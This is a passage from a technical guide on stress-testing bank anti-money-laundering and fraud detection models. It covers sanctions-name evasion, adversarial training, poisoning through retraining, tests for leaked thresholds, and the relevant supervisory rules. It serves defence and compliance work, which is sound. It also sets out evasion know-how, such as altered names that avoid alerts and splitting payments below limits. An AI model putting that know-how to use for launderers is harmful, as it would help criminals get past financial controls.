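Leakage could also make a model look robust. If its score depends partly on future information, an attacker who changes today's payments can't alter that part of the score, so the attack will seem to fail. In live use the model wouldn't have that information, and the same attack might succeed.

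### Sanctions screening with altered names

Banks must also stop payments to people and organisations under sanctions. Screening software compares the names in a payment with those on official lists and raises an alert when two are similar enough. The simplest way to evade it is to write a name differently, and this is easier to test than laundering because the tester knows which names should trigger an alert.

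The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs such tests on the firms it supervises. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90% of the alerts identified the right party when the test used names exactly as they appeared on the list, and 75% did when the names had small differences, such as a changed spelling. Both figures improved during the programme.

The FCA's published figures are shares of the alerts, not of the names tested. Suppose a firm screens 100 altered names and its system raises 60 alerts, 45 of which identify the right party. The firm would score 75%, even though the system missed 55 of the 100 names. The figures therefore describe something like precision and don't give an evasion rate. A bank that runs its own test should count the names that produced no correct alert.

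The FCA also found that, in some systems, a title in a name lowered the similarity score enough to prevent an alert. Other systems excluded certain kinds of name by default or failed on very long names. Several firms had to ask their software vendor why an alert hadn't appeared. One retail bank processed payments for a newly sanctioned person because its rules for spelling and pronunciation were inadequate. A test with a few hundred altered names could reveal weaknesses like these, and banks should repeat it whenever the vendor changes the matching rules.

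Part of the difficulty is that common matching methods compare spelling rather than meaning. Edit distance, for example, counts the letters added, removed or replaced to turn one name into another. Changing "Limited" to "Ltd" takes four steps, although the meaning is the same, while changing "Marlin" to "Merlin" takes only one and may produce the name of a different company.

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve staff members Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested whether language models do better. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists and paired each with four alternatives: an exact copy, an unrelated entry, a variation that referred to the same organisation or address, and a near match that referred to a different one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the variations and near matches, and eight other language models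 judged the pairs.

Across a range of thresholds, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives on average than the best traditional method and detected 11% more true matches. The smaller models matched that gain in detection and cut false positives by 80%. The main drawback was that the larger models took more than 10,000 times as long as the traditional methods. Sending only the uncertain cases to a language model reduced the total time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, but the system was still thousands of times slower than traditional matching alone.

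GPT-4o wrote plausible variations of the names without seeing how any system scored them, so the test resembles a random baseline more than a search for weaknesses. The test also left out people's names, which can have many spellings when they come from another alphabet, and it compared names one pair at a time instead of checking each against a full list. A bank considering a language model for this work should test it on people's names and against full lists, then have a tester revise the names the model catches to see how many eventually get through.

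## Fixing weaknesses and watching for evasion in live payments

A bank that finds a weakness should work out its cause before retraining, because retraining won't help if the model never receives the information it needs. Adversarial training, which trains a model on examples altered to evade it, helps mainly against the kinds of alteration it covers, so the bank has to test the repaired model with new attacks. Retraining can also teach the new model to miss the same kinds of payments, because those that evaded the old model enter the training data labelled as legitimate. Tests can't cover everything, so the bank should also look for signs of evasion in live payments, such as too many payments just below a secret limit.

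### Finding the cause

| Cause | What the test shows | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Altered payments have much the same features as legitimate ones, but an investigator who reads the full history can tell them apart | Add a feature that captures the difference | The bank may need new data |
| Hard threshold | A tiny change in one value stops the alert | Vary or randomise the threshold | Some payments that always raised an alert now do so only sometimes |
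| Thin training data | Random changes do almost as much harm as searched ones | Add more varied examples of the crime | Invented examples may not resemble real laundering |
| Brittle model | Searched changes do far more harm than random ones | Use adversarial training or add an unlike detector | More false alarms, or more models to maintain |

In the worked example from the section on test design, the bank lost 50 of its 700 catches to random changes and 280 to changes found by search. This suggests that the model is brittle, because it still works under ordinary variation but has weaknesses that a search can find. To check, the bank can train a different type of model on the same features and use it to score the altered payments. If the second model catches most of them, the features contain enough information to detect them. If it misses them too, the bank may need a new feature.

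A fix can take weeks to build and approve. Until it is ready, a temporary rule can send an investigator any payments that match the pattern found in testing. The bank should also search the past year's payments for the same pattern, in case criminals found the weakness first.

### New features, random thresholds and second detectors

A new feature is most useful if it helps to predict crime and a launderer can't easily change it. The age of an account, for example, is harder to manipulate than the size of a payment. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on neural networks that detect card fraud or predict loan default. On one set of online card payments, about 94 attacks per run succeeded when the attacker could change any feature as long as the record stayed valid. That fell to about 4 when the attacker could change only the features that a fraudster controls. On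 loan data, the same restriction gave no protection, and about 2,800 attacks succeeded, because applicants could change the features the model relied on.

Randomizing a payment limit makes it less useful to launderers if it leaks. If a rule flags every payment of €10,000 or more, a launderer who knows the limit can make 11 payments of €9,900 without triggering an alert. If the bank instead picks a limit of €8,000 or €12,000 at random for each payment, the chance that all 11 pass is 1 in 2,048. The launderer could stay below €8,000 but would need more payments to move the same sum. However, the bank would miss about half of the payments between €10,000 and €12,000, all of which the fixed limit would have flagged.

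Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, studied this idea with proofs and three general datasets, none of which they present as a test of laundering detection. They assume that people know which classifiers an organisation chooses between, but not which one it will apply to them. Choosing randomly between two decision trees worked better than using the best single tree when it was moderately difficult for people to change their behaviour, and adding more trees helped little. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) had already shown that randomness can improve accuracy when a classifier uses a single feature.

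Geary and Gouk also found that keeping one fixed classifier secret could work better than randomising when people acted alone, but the advantage disappeared once they pooled a few observations. A laundering group with many accounts could pool observations too, although it would have less to share because AML alerts are confidential. The bank should therefore draw a new random limit for each payment, because a limit drawn once and kept has the same weakness as a fixed secret classifier.

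The benefit of adding a second detector depends on how the bank combines it with the first. Zeng and colleagues compared three defences by PR-AUC under attack. One was clipping, which pulls extreme values back into the normal range before scoring. Another averaged the scores of a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network.

| Data | Neural network, no defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Average of three models |
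|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online card payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Anonymised card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

The average did well only on the anonymised card payments, where the researchers could not tell which changes were realistic and the scores varied widely between runs. It did very badly on two of the other three datasets. Zeng and colleagues warn that the last column compares different kinds of model, so it doesn't directly test a defence for the neural network.

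If a bank averages the scores of two detectors, an attacker who fools one of them lowers the combined score. If one detector gives a payment 0.02 and the other gives it 0.60, the average is only 0.31. The bank can instead take part of the daily alerts from each detector, so that an attacker has to evade both. This works best if the detectors use different features, as in the larger mix of models that Zaytsev and colleagues tested.

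### Adversarial training, step by step

Heijmans and colleagues, whose defence prevented much of the damage on simulated laundering data, express the aim of adversarial training as

min over θ of [ max over G′ in B(G, Δ) of L(f_θ(G′), y) ]

Here G is the original set of payments, and B(G, Δ) contains every version of it that an attacker could produce within the budget Δ. The model f has weights θ, y stands for the correct labels, and the loss L measures how wrong the model's answers are. The inner part is a search for the most harmful version of the payments, and the outer part is a search for the weights that minimize the loss on that version.

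In practice, training alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of payments and the model's current weights.
2. Search for permitted changes to the illicit payments that raise the loss as much as possible.
3. Recalculate the features and keep the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on both the original and the altered payments.
5. Attack the new weights and repeat, until results stop improving on payments kept out of training.

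Step 5 needs a new search because training on the worst change can make a different change the worst. A common loss for an illicit payment is −ln(score), so a payment that scores 0.60 has a loss of 0.51. Suppose the budget allows three alternative changes, which would lower the score to 0.50, 0.35 or 0.20. The third is the most harmful, with a loss of 1.61. Training on it might raise that score to 0.45 but lower the second score from 0.35 to 0.30. The second change would then be the most harmful, with a loss of 1.20, and a model trained only on the original worst case would still be vulnerable to it.

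Tree ensembles don't usually allow small adjustments to all their weights, so a bank has to work in rounds. It attacks the model, adds the successful examples to the training data, trains a new model and attacks again.

The method's main limit is that training does not prepare the model for changes outside B, because those changes never affect the loss in the formula.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) measured how well protection against one attack carries over to another. They trained models to predict loan default on data in which an attack had altered 20% of the examples, and tested each model against several attacks. The table gives ROC AUC for a transformer, a type of neural network. The gradient attack shifts, by a fixed amount, each feature that an applicant can change, while the noise replaces some values with extreme ones.

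| Training data | No attack | Gradient attack | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Includes gradient attacks | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.858 |
| Includes noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.879 |
| Includes several attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.875 |

Training the model on either gradient attacks or noise did not make it more resistant to the other. Training on a mixture of both gave the most balanced protection, with almost no loss of performance when there was no attack.

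The score of 0.980 is suspiciously good, because the same model scored only 0.901 on unaltered data. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that their gradient attack leaves a regular pattern, which the model learns to recognise. A bank's test software could leave a similar trace, for example by giving every altered payment an unusual number of cents. The repaired model would then detect that trace instead of laundering. Making some of the same changes to legitimate payments in the training data reduces this risk.

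After training on gradient attacks, their logistic regression scored 0.898 on unaltered data and 0.947 under attack. An attack designed for that model would have moved every altered score in the attacker's favour, so it could not have made defaulters easier to find. The altered records must therefore have come from an attack on a different version of the model, and the high scores don't show how the retrained model would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

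### Deciding whether the repaired model is better

Suppose the bank in the worked example repairs its model by adversarial training and tests it on the same 1,000 illicit payments, again with 5,000 alerts.

| | Old model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, no attack | 700 | 680 |
| Caught, new attack within the same budget | 420 | 600 |
| Precision, no attack | 14% | 13.6% |
| Precision under attack | 8.4% | 12% |

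The repaired model misses 20 more payments if nobody adapts and 180 fewer if everybody does. Real criminals will fall somewhere in between. If a share p of the illicit payments comes from criminals who adapt as well as the simulated attacker, the old model catches 700 − 280p payments and the repaired one catches 680 − 80p. Both models catch the same number when p is 10%.

| Share of payments from criminals who adapt | Old model catches | Repaired model catches |
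|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 680 |
| 5% | 686 | 676 |
| 10% | 672 | 672 |
| 25% | 630 | 660 |
| 50% | 560 | 640 |

Nobody knows the true share, but managers can usually judge whether it is likely to exceed 10%. The break-even share also depends on the size of the payments. If payments from adaptive criminals are worth three times as much as the others, the repair breaks even at about 3.6%, because each additional payment caught under attack counts three times as much.

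The bank should also look at which 20 payments it would lose. If they all involve one kind of crime, such as terrorist financing, it may need a separate rule for them before releasing the model. The difference could be partly chance. Suppose the repaired model catches 30 payments that the old one missed, and misses 50 that the old one caught. If the payments were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about √80, or 9, so a loss of 20 would be fairly convincing evidence of a real decline. If the payments came from only 50 separate schemes, the uncertainty would be much greater.

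The figure of 600 is meaningful only if it comes from a new search against the repaired model. Replaying the old altered payments might give 690, because the model has just trained on similar payments, but a criminal would look for changes that still work. The tester should include at least one search method that the repair team didn't use. If the new attack finds a different weakness, the bank has to diagnose it too.

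### How retraining can teach a model to miss crime

Banks retrain their models because customers' habits change. *AdvBench*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano (Biarese, 2023), explains that retraining can turn evasion into poisoning. A fraudulent payment that passes the detector enters the bank's records as legitimate. When the bank next retrains, the model learns to treat such payments as normal. The payment also becomes part of the victim's history, so a larger theft later may look less unusual.

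In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) at the same university simulated this with real transfers from an Italian bank, to which they added mostly synthetic frauds. A simulated attacker controlled 30 customers' accounts for two months and tried to steal larger sums after each success, while the bank retrained its detector every one or two weeks. As in Carminati and colleagues' experiment, the attacker rehearsed on a surrogate model. The researchers tested six detectors, including a support vector machine, which here separates fraud from legitimate payments with a weighted sum of the features.

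They also designed a countermeasure, which a bank applies whenever it retrains:

1. Train the detector as usual.
2. Copy some genuine transfers and keep their amounts and times, which a careful thief would imitate. Change details that a thief can't easily match, such as the recipient and the internet connection.
3. Score the copies and keep those that the detector accepts as legitimate.
4. Put them in the training data in place of the originals, labelled as fraud, and train the detector again.

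The table shows the average theft in thousands of euros when the bank retrained every two weeks.

| Detector | Black-box | Black-box, with countermeasure | White-box | White-box, with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
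| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |

The countermeasure reduced the average loss for every detector, although the active learning system hardly improved against black-box attackers and lost more than before in some individual tests. White-box attackers still avoided detection almost completely, but they had fewer payments that could get past the stronger detectors.

Paladini and colleagues found that other defences did little. They tried filters that remove unusual records from the training data, but the frauds didn't stand out because they imitated normal payments. They also tried adversarial training, using examples from a gradient attack borrowed from image recognition. This reduced theft from the neural network by 4% to 6% against grey-box and white-box attackers but increased theft by 13% against black-box attackers. Their own countermeasure reduced theft from the same network by 35% to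 65%, which again suggests that the training examples have to resemble the attack.

The countermeasure increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A system that had raised 5,000 false alarms would raise between about 5,700 and 9,100. At a bank with a fixed number of alerts, the extra false alarms would push some real cases below the threshold. The countermeasure also worked better against an attacker's first theft than against later ones. Once a fraud had gone undetected and entered the training data, the detector was worse at recognising similar frauds.

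The study doesn't show how much of the loss came from poisoning, because it has no comparison detector that was never retrained. It compares only weekly and fortnightly retraining, and the choice made little overall difference. The attacker was also designed to try to steal more over time, so rising thefts don't prove that the model was getting worse. Paladini and colleagues assume that a victim is safe only once the detector flags a fraud, whereas many real victims would complain. That assumption probably exaggerates the danger for payment fraud, but it suits laundering, where a wrong label may never be corrected.

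Someone inside the bank could corrupt the labels directly. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of research on AI in finance, describes an experiment on insurance claims in which reversing 5% of the labels cut recall for fraud from 88% to 47%. In AML, an investigator who dismissed genuine cases because of bribery or haste would create similar false labels.

Each retraining also gives the bank a chance to catch the problem before releasing the new model. The bank should test both the old and new models on a fixed set of known crimes and attacked examples. If the repaired model catches 600 attacked payments and its successor catches only 540, the bank should find out why before using the successor. It should also have a second person recheck a sample of dismissed alerts before they become training labels, and look for groups of connected accounts that supply an unusual share of the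 new "legitimate" examples. The bank should keep the previous model available in case it has to switch back.

### Testing for a leaked threshold

Even a well-tested system can fail if an employee tells criminals where a limit lies. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) presents a way to look for such leaks in ordinary payment data. "Smurfing" means splitting a large payment into smaller ones to stay below a limit. If launderers know the limit, there should be more payments than expected just below it and fewer above it.

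The difficulty is knowing how many payments there would be without smurfing. Jensen and colleagues estimate this in four steps:

1. Group the payments by the logarithm of their size, with the limit as the boundary between two groups.
2. Leave out the groups around the limit and fit a smooth curve, a polynomial, to the rest.
3. Use the curve to predict how many payments should fall in the groups they left out. Add the surplus below the limit to the shortfall above it, as a share of all payments.
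4. Redraw the data at random 10,000 times and repeat the calculation. If at least 95% of the results are above zero, treat this as evidence of smurfing.

For example, the curve might predict 2,000 payments just below the limit when the bank sees 2,240. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, the standard deviation is √2,000, or about 45. The surplus of 240 is about 5.4 standard deviations, far more than chance would normally produce. If the curve also predicts 1,500 payments above the limit and the bank sees 1,400, the surplus and shortfall add up to 340 payments, or 0.68% of a total of 50,000.

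The figure of 5.4 standard deviations assumes that the curve is exact. If its prediction has a standard error of 5%, or 100 payments, the total uncertainty rises to about 110 payments and the surplus is only 2.2 standard deviations. A bank that tested 50 limits would expect chance alone to produce a surplus that large at about 0.7 of them. Payments also aren't fully independent, since one employer may pay 200 people the same salary. Customers like round numbers, and a bank's own transfer limits can create clusters unrelated to crime.

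Jensen and colleagues first tried the method on simulated payments. It detected the smurfing in every version of the test when they split 0.5% of the payments. When they split 0.1%, it detected the smurfing in two of the three versions with 250,000 payments, but in neither of the two versions with 50,000. Real data may be harder because the simulated payments were designed to follow a smooth distribution.

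The researchers then ran the test on two types of payment from 2019 at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. The bank kept the payment types and limits secret. The researchers found no evidence of smurfing for either type.

The result is less reassuring for the rarer type. In one version of the test, its estimate was −3.22%, while the estimates for the more common type were much closer to zero. The negative estimate means that the curve predicted a larger share of payments below the limit, or a smaller share above it, than the bank saw. Resampling the data measures chance variation but doesn't correct a badly fitting curve. In the matching simulation, splitting 0.5% of payments raised the estimate by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the same amount of smurfing could have gone unnoticed in the real data.

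Spar Nord later stopped using the limit for the rarer type, so Jensen and colleagues could check a second time. They compared payments in the month before the change with those in the same period a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). This result is also consistent with no leak, but launderers who had learned the old limit might not have known that the bank had dropped it.

The method depends on two assumptions about criminals, which the researchers did not test. The first is that criminals don't split the very largest payments, so the far end of the curve reflects normal behaviour. Bank staff considered this likely for the payments in the study, but it might not hold for property purchases. The second is that launderers keep their payments close to the limit because smaller payments mean more work. A cautious group might accept the extra work and spread its payments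 over a wide range, leaving no cluster to detect.

A null result therefore can't prove that a limit is still secret. Criminals may know it without using it, or may use it too rarely for the test to detect. At the 0.1% level, 49 large payments in the smaller simulated dataset were split into 106 smaller ones without the test detecting it, and 49 payments could involve a lot of money. The test also can't detect leaks about a model's features or weights. Jensen and colleagues recommend that users run simulations with their own figures, which a bank can do by adding invented smurfing to its real data and recording the smallest amount that the test detects.

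If the test finds a surplus, it can't identify which of the 2,240 payments are suspicious. Investigators can start with accounts that repeatedly pay amounts just below the limit, and check whether the same cluster appears among customers to whom the rule doesn't apply. The bank can also change the limit and tell as few people as possible. If a new cluster then forms just below it, someone is probably still passing on information, and the bank has a short list of people who knew the new limit.

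## What supervisors expect and what records to keep

Adversarial testing of a bank's AML model is mostly voluntary. US law requires independent testing of a bank's AML programme, and EU law requires security testing and a policy on encryption, but none of the rules below specifically requires an evasion test of a monitoring model. The bank therefore needs to record why it chose its tests, what the results were and what it did about them. Because these records also show how to evade the model, few people should be able to read all of them.

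### Law, guidance and voluntary standards

The main US text on bank models is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers US anti-money-laundering law, has proposed new programme rules in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). A voluntary framework for AI in finance accompanied the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. New York State and the EU have their own binding rules.

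| Text | Status | Date | Relevance to detection models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act (US) | Law | 1970, with minimum programme standards since 2001 | Requires independent testing of the AML programme |
| FinCEN's programme rule (US) | Proposal | April 2026 | Would focus enforcement on serious failures |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Guidance | 17 April 2026 | Covers validation, monitoring and documentation |
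| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (US) | Voluntary | 19 February 2026 | Lists 230 control objectives |
| Part 504 (New York) | Law | January 2017 | Requires testing of monitoring systems from end to end |
| Part 500 (New York) | Law | March 2017, amended November 2023 | Requires encryption of sensitive business information |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU) | Law | Applies since 17 January 2025 | Covers encryption, keys and simulated intrusions |
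| AI Act (EU) | Law | In force since August 2024, applies in stages | Has a robustness duty, but only for high-risk systems |
| Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (EU) | Law | Applies from 10 July 2027 | Requires human involvement in some automated decisions |

### US guidance on models

SR 26-2 replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011 and a 2021 statement on how that guidance applied to AML systems. The OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). A bank whose validation policy still cites any of these three older documents needs to update the policy.

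The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve writes that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". But according to a footnote, supervisors can act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. An examiner could therefore act if a neglected model put the bank in breach of AML law.

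The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It covers a gradient-boosting score but excludes fixed rules with no such theory behind them, as well as generative and agentic AI. If a bank uses rules and a scoring model to raise alerts and a language model to review them, only the scoring model is clearly within the guidance. A rule is harder to classify if analysts used statistical tuning to set its threshold. The Federal Reserve leaves banks to decide on controls for tools outside the guidance, and the OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The bank still needs to test the rules, scoring model and language model together, even if the guidance doesn't cover them all.

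SR 26-2 gives banks several reasons to test AML models thoroughly, though it doesn't mention adversarial testing or encryption. The Federal Reserve generally considers models that help meet regulatory requirements riskier than other models, and says more important models warrant more rigorous oversight. An AML model exists largely to meet a legal duty, so a bank can justify spending more on testing it than on a marketing model of similar complexity.

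The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are knowledgeable, independent and influential enough to get problems fixed. A separate team of testers will usually have the knowledge and independence but may lack the influence. If the manager who owns the model can ignore the team's findings, the testing isn't effective challenge, however skilled the attacks are.

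Outcomes analysis, another part of validation, compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Back-testing is the usual example. An adversarial test with invented laundering has only simulated outcomes, so it fits better under the guidance's advice to identify a model's limitations, and a bank should describe it that way. In the earlier worked example, recall fell to 42% under attack. If the bank reported that figure as outcomes analysis, an examiner might mistake it for the share of real laundering that the model catches.

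Banks that buy their models should validate them too, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The guidance allows an outside party to do the validation, so a bank could ask the vendor to let independent testers attack the model on the vendor's premises, using the bank's own thresholds and a sample of payments like those its customers make. A general certificate that the vendor has tested its product is weaker evidence, because another client's customers and thresholds may be very different.

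The Federal Reserve recommends looking at risk across models that share data or assumptions. A bank that adds a second detector to repair a weakness in the first should therefore record which features both use.

### What FinCEN's proposal would change

US law already requires banks to have an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing, which bank staff or an outside party can do. FinCEN proposes to keep these elements but to separate the design of a programme from its operation. Once a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could take major action under the programme rule only over a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions, according to its summary of the proposal (FinCEN, 2026).

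One of FinCEN's examples of a serious failure is a monitoring system that doesn't capture "material volumes or types of transactions". The phrase most naturally refers to payments that never reach the system, perhaps because a data feed is missing. A model that receives the payments but consistently scores one type of laundering too low might also qualify, though the wording is unclear on this point.

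FinCEN lists independent testing and internal reports among the ways a bank might learn of such a failure, and says a bank that doesn't reasonably address the warnings would risk enforcement. If the bank in the worked example filed the 42% result and did nothing, the file would later prove that it knew about the weakness. The file would help the bank if it also recorded that the bank had found the cause, put a temporary rule in place and retested the repaired model.

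A model's weaknesses remain if the bank doesn't test it, though some managers may conclude that not testing is safer. An investigation into a real laundering case could expose those weaknesses, and the bank would then have no record of having looked for them.

The proposal would also require banks to update their risk assessments promptly after any change that they know, or have reason to know, significantly alters their money-laundering risk. The theft of a good detection model or the leak of a threshold could be such a change. A bank should therefore involve its AML officer, as well as its IT staff, when a model is stolen.

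None of this was final by late October. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the Federal Reserve published its own matching proposal on 7 July and still describes the other agencies' rules as proposed. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule* (2026) notes that, under FinCEN's proposal, innovation, including machine learning, could help a bank show that its programme is effective. The bank would still need evidence that the new model catches more crime than the system it replaced.

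### New York's rules

New York sets more specific rules for the banks it licenses. Part 504 requires them to test transaction monitoring before and after it goes live, including the data, detection logic, model validation and output. They must document their detection scenarios and the underlying assumptions and thresholds, and keep reviewing whether all of these are still suitable. Each year the board or a senior officer must certify compliance, and the bank must keep the supporting records for five years. If the bank finds that a system needs material improvement, it must document the problem and how it plans to fix it.

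A New York bank can include tests with simulated attackers in its regular review, although Part 504 doesn't mention them. A test that shows how easily launderers could get around a threshold helps the bank judge whether that threshold is still suitable.

New York's cybersecurity rule, Part 500, requires financial firms to encrypt non-public information in storage and when they send it over outside networks. Non-public information includes business information whose disclosure would materially harm the firm's operations or security. A strong detection model probably qualifies, but a weak one that criminals can already evade might not. If encrypting stored data isn't feasible, the firm's chief information security officer can give written approval for another form of protection.

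### The 230 control objectives

The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. It adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), ZwillGen calls the Financial Services framework non-binding but expects examiners, auditors and companies negotiating contracts to use it as a reference.

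KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by contributors to the framework, explains how it works. A firm first answers a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. Only 21 objectives apply at the first stage, and all 230 apply at the last. The description of the third stage refers to firms with no internal models, so a bank that builds its own fraud detector will probably be in the last stage.

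A reference guide offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, for a total of 1,150 controls and 920 examples. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the guide, which is more than 400 pages long, particularly to auditors. The examples are only illustrations, and collecting all of them would take time away from testing. A detection team should begin with the objectives that concern attacks on models.

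Summaries of the framework tend not to cover its objectives on evasion and stolen models. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) highlights ten objectives for lawyers, on subjects such as privacy, contracts and legal compliance, and none deals with either threat. The framework follows the numbering of NIST's general framework, which puts security and resilience under Measure 2.7, so a bank should look there first.

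NIST's advice for that category, in a copy published by myctrl.tools, includes strengthening defences in response to tests and real events, and using watermarks to deter model extraction. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that reappears in a copy. It could help a software company prove that a competitor had copied its product, but it would do little to stop a criminal who keeps the copy private.

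Two other US documents are closer to the subject. NIST (2026) published a draft outline in January that matches attacks on predictive AI, which includes detection models, with controls from its standard security catalogue. It assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme. Debevoise's *Treasury’s Report on AI (Part 2)* (2024), a law firm's account of an earlier Treasury report, discusses evasion and model extraction. To counter evasion, it suggests combining adversarial training with stress testing, and keeping human oversight until the firm trusts the system to decide alone.

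The framework predates SR 26-2 by two months, and KPMG lists the old 2011 guidance among its references. A bank that uses the framework to organise its records should check those references against the new text.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act addresses attacks on models in the most direct legal language, but it probably doesn't apply to most fraud and AML detectors. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including data poisoning, inputs designed to cause errors and attacks on confidentiality. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an explicit exception for detecting financial fraud. Banks' AML monitoring is not on the list. A bank that also used its AML score to decide who gets a loan would find it much harder to argue that the system isn't high-risk.

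The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses on that list, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The delay makes little difference for an ordinary detection model, and a bank can still use Article 15 as a checklist.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks to protect data in storage, in use and in transit, whether or not their systems use AI. More detailed rules under the act require an encryption policy and control of each key from creation to destruction. Banks must encrypt data in use where necessary or, if that isn't possible, process it in a separate, protected environment. How much of this applies to a model file depends on how the bank classifies the file, so the bank should classify it explicitly and record the reason.

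DORA also requires selected institutions to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Skilled testers imitate real attackers and try to break into live systems that support important functions. The test could show whether an intruder can reach the model store or obtain a key, but it wouldn't normally show whether the model misses laundering. A bank could ask the testers to include the detection model among their targets, then use the result to update the intruder row of its threat model.

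From July 2027, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will let banks use AI in decisions about customers, but a person must be meaningfully involved in decisions such as refusing or closing an account. Customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a SAR. A bank should therefore record who reviewed each decision and what they considered, because approving every recommendation within seconds would be poor evidence of meaningful involvement.

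### The evidence file

An examiner or auditor should be able to follow the work from the list of models to the decision to accept any remaining weakness. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats documentation as a way to track recommendations, responses and exceptions, and the file below tracks them for attacks on a detection model.

| Item | What it should contain | How an examiner could check it |
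|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Each version's hash, owner and locations, and the people who control its keys | Look for a copy that is missing from the list |
| Access logs | Key requests, downloads and threshold changes | Compare key requests with server restarts |
| Threat model | Who could obtain the weights, feature code, thresholds and data | Compare it with current access rights |
| Test plan | The nine design decisions, from target to stopping rule | Confirm that the plan is older than the first result |
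| Results | Catches with no attack, random changes and searched changes, with the uncertainty | Recalculate recall from the raw counts |
| Repairs | The cause, the change and who approved it | Match the approved version with the one in use |
| Retest | A new search against the repaired model | Confirm that the testers did more than replay old examples |
| Accepted risks | What remains, who accepted it and until when | Look for overdue reviews |

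The log check is simple for a small system. The four scoring servers in the earlier encryption example should make about 208 key requests a year. If the log shows 211, the bank should be able to explain the three extra requests. Two might come from an emergency restart and one from a recovery exercise. If nobody can explain a request, the bank should investigate it as a possible theft.

The results should include every completed run, even those that found nothing. Otherwise a team could run an attack ten times and file only the result it preferred. If a search found no real weakness, the file should also record whether it found one that the testers had planted.

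The file should also give results with and without an attack. The repaired model in the previous section caught slightly less than the old one without an attack, but far more under attack. Someone who saw only the results without an attack might ask why the bank released a worse model. The file should record that managers expected more than 10% of illicit payments to come from criminals who adapt, and why they expected this.

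The repaired model still missed 400 of the 1,000 illicit payments when attacked. An examiner would learn very little from an entry that lists this only as a "medium residual risk". A better entry would record that the model missed 40% of the illicit test payments, that the head of AML accepted this until the end of June, and that investigators will review 50 additional payments a week until then. It should also list what would require an earlier review, such as a suspected leak or a retrained model that misses more than 45%.

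A smaller bank that buys its model doesn't need a file this long. It could keep an inventory entry, the vendor's test results, the contract terms on security, and a few tests of its own. It should still name someone responsible for any weakness it accepts. If the vendor refuses to share results, the bank should record the refusal and what it did instead.

### Who may read it

A complete evidence file identifies payments that the model missed, so the bank should split it into a summary and an annex encrypted with its own key. The summary can give the rates, attack budget, type of weakness and progress of the repair. The annex can hold the payments, exact thresholds and search settings. The summary should also include a hash of the annex, so that an examiner can later confirm that nobody has changed the annex.

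The summary is enough for the board and most managers, while the testers and the repair team need parts of the annex. Internal auditors should be able to read a sample of the annex, since a summary can't prove that the test happened as described. A vendor should receive the findings on its own product, without the bank's thresholds or other clients' data.

The bank can't withhold the annex from a supervisor with a legal right to see it, but it can offer to show it on a controlled machine instead of emailing it. If the supervisor needs a copy, the bank should agree on an encrypted channel and record what it sent. The ban on tipping off still applies to any real SARs in the test data, so outside testers and vendors may not be allowed to see them even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement.

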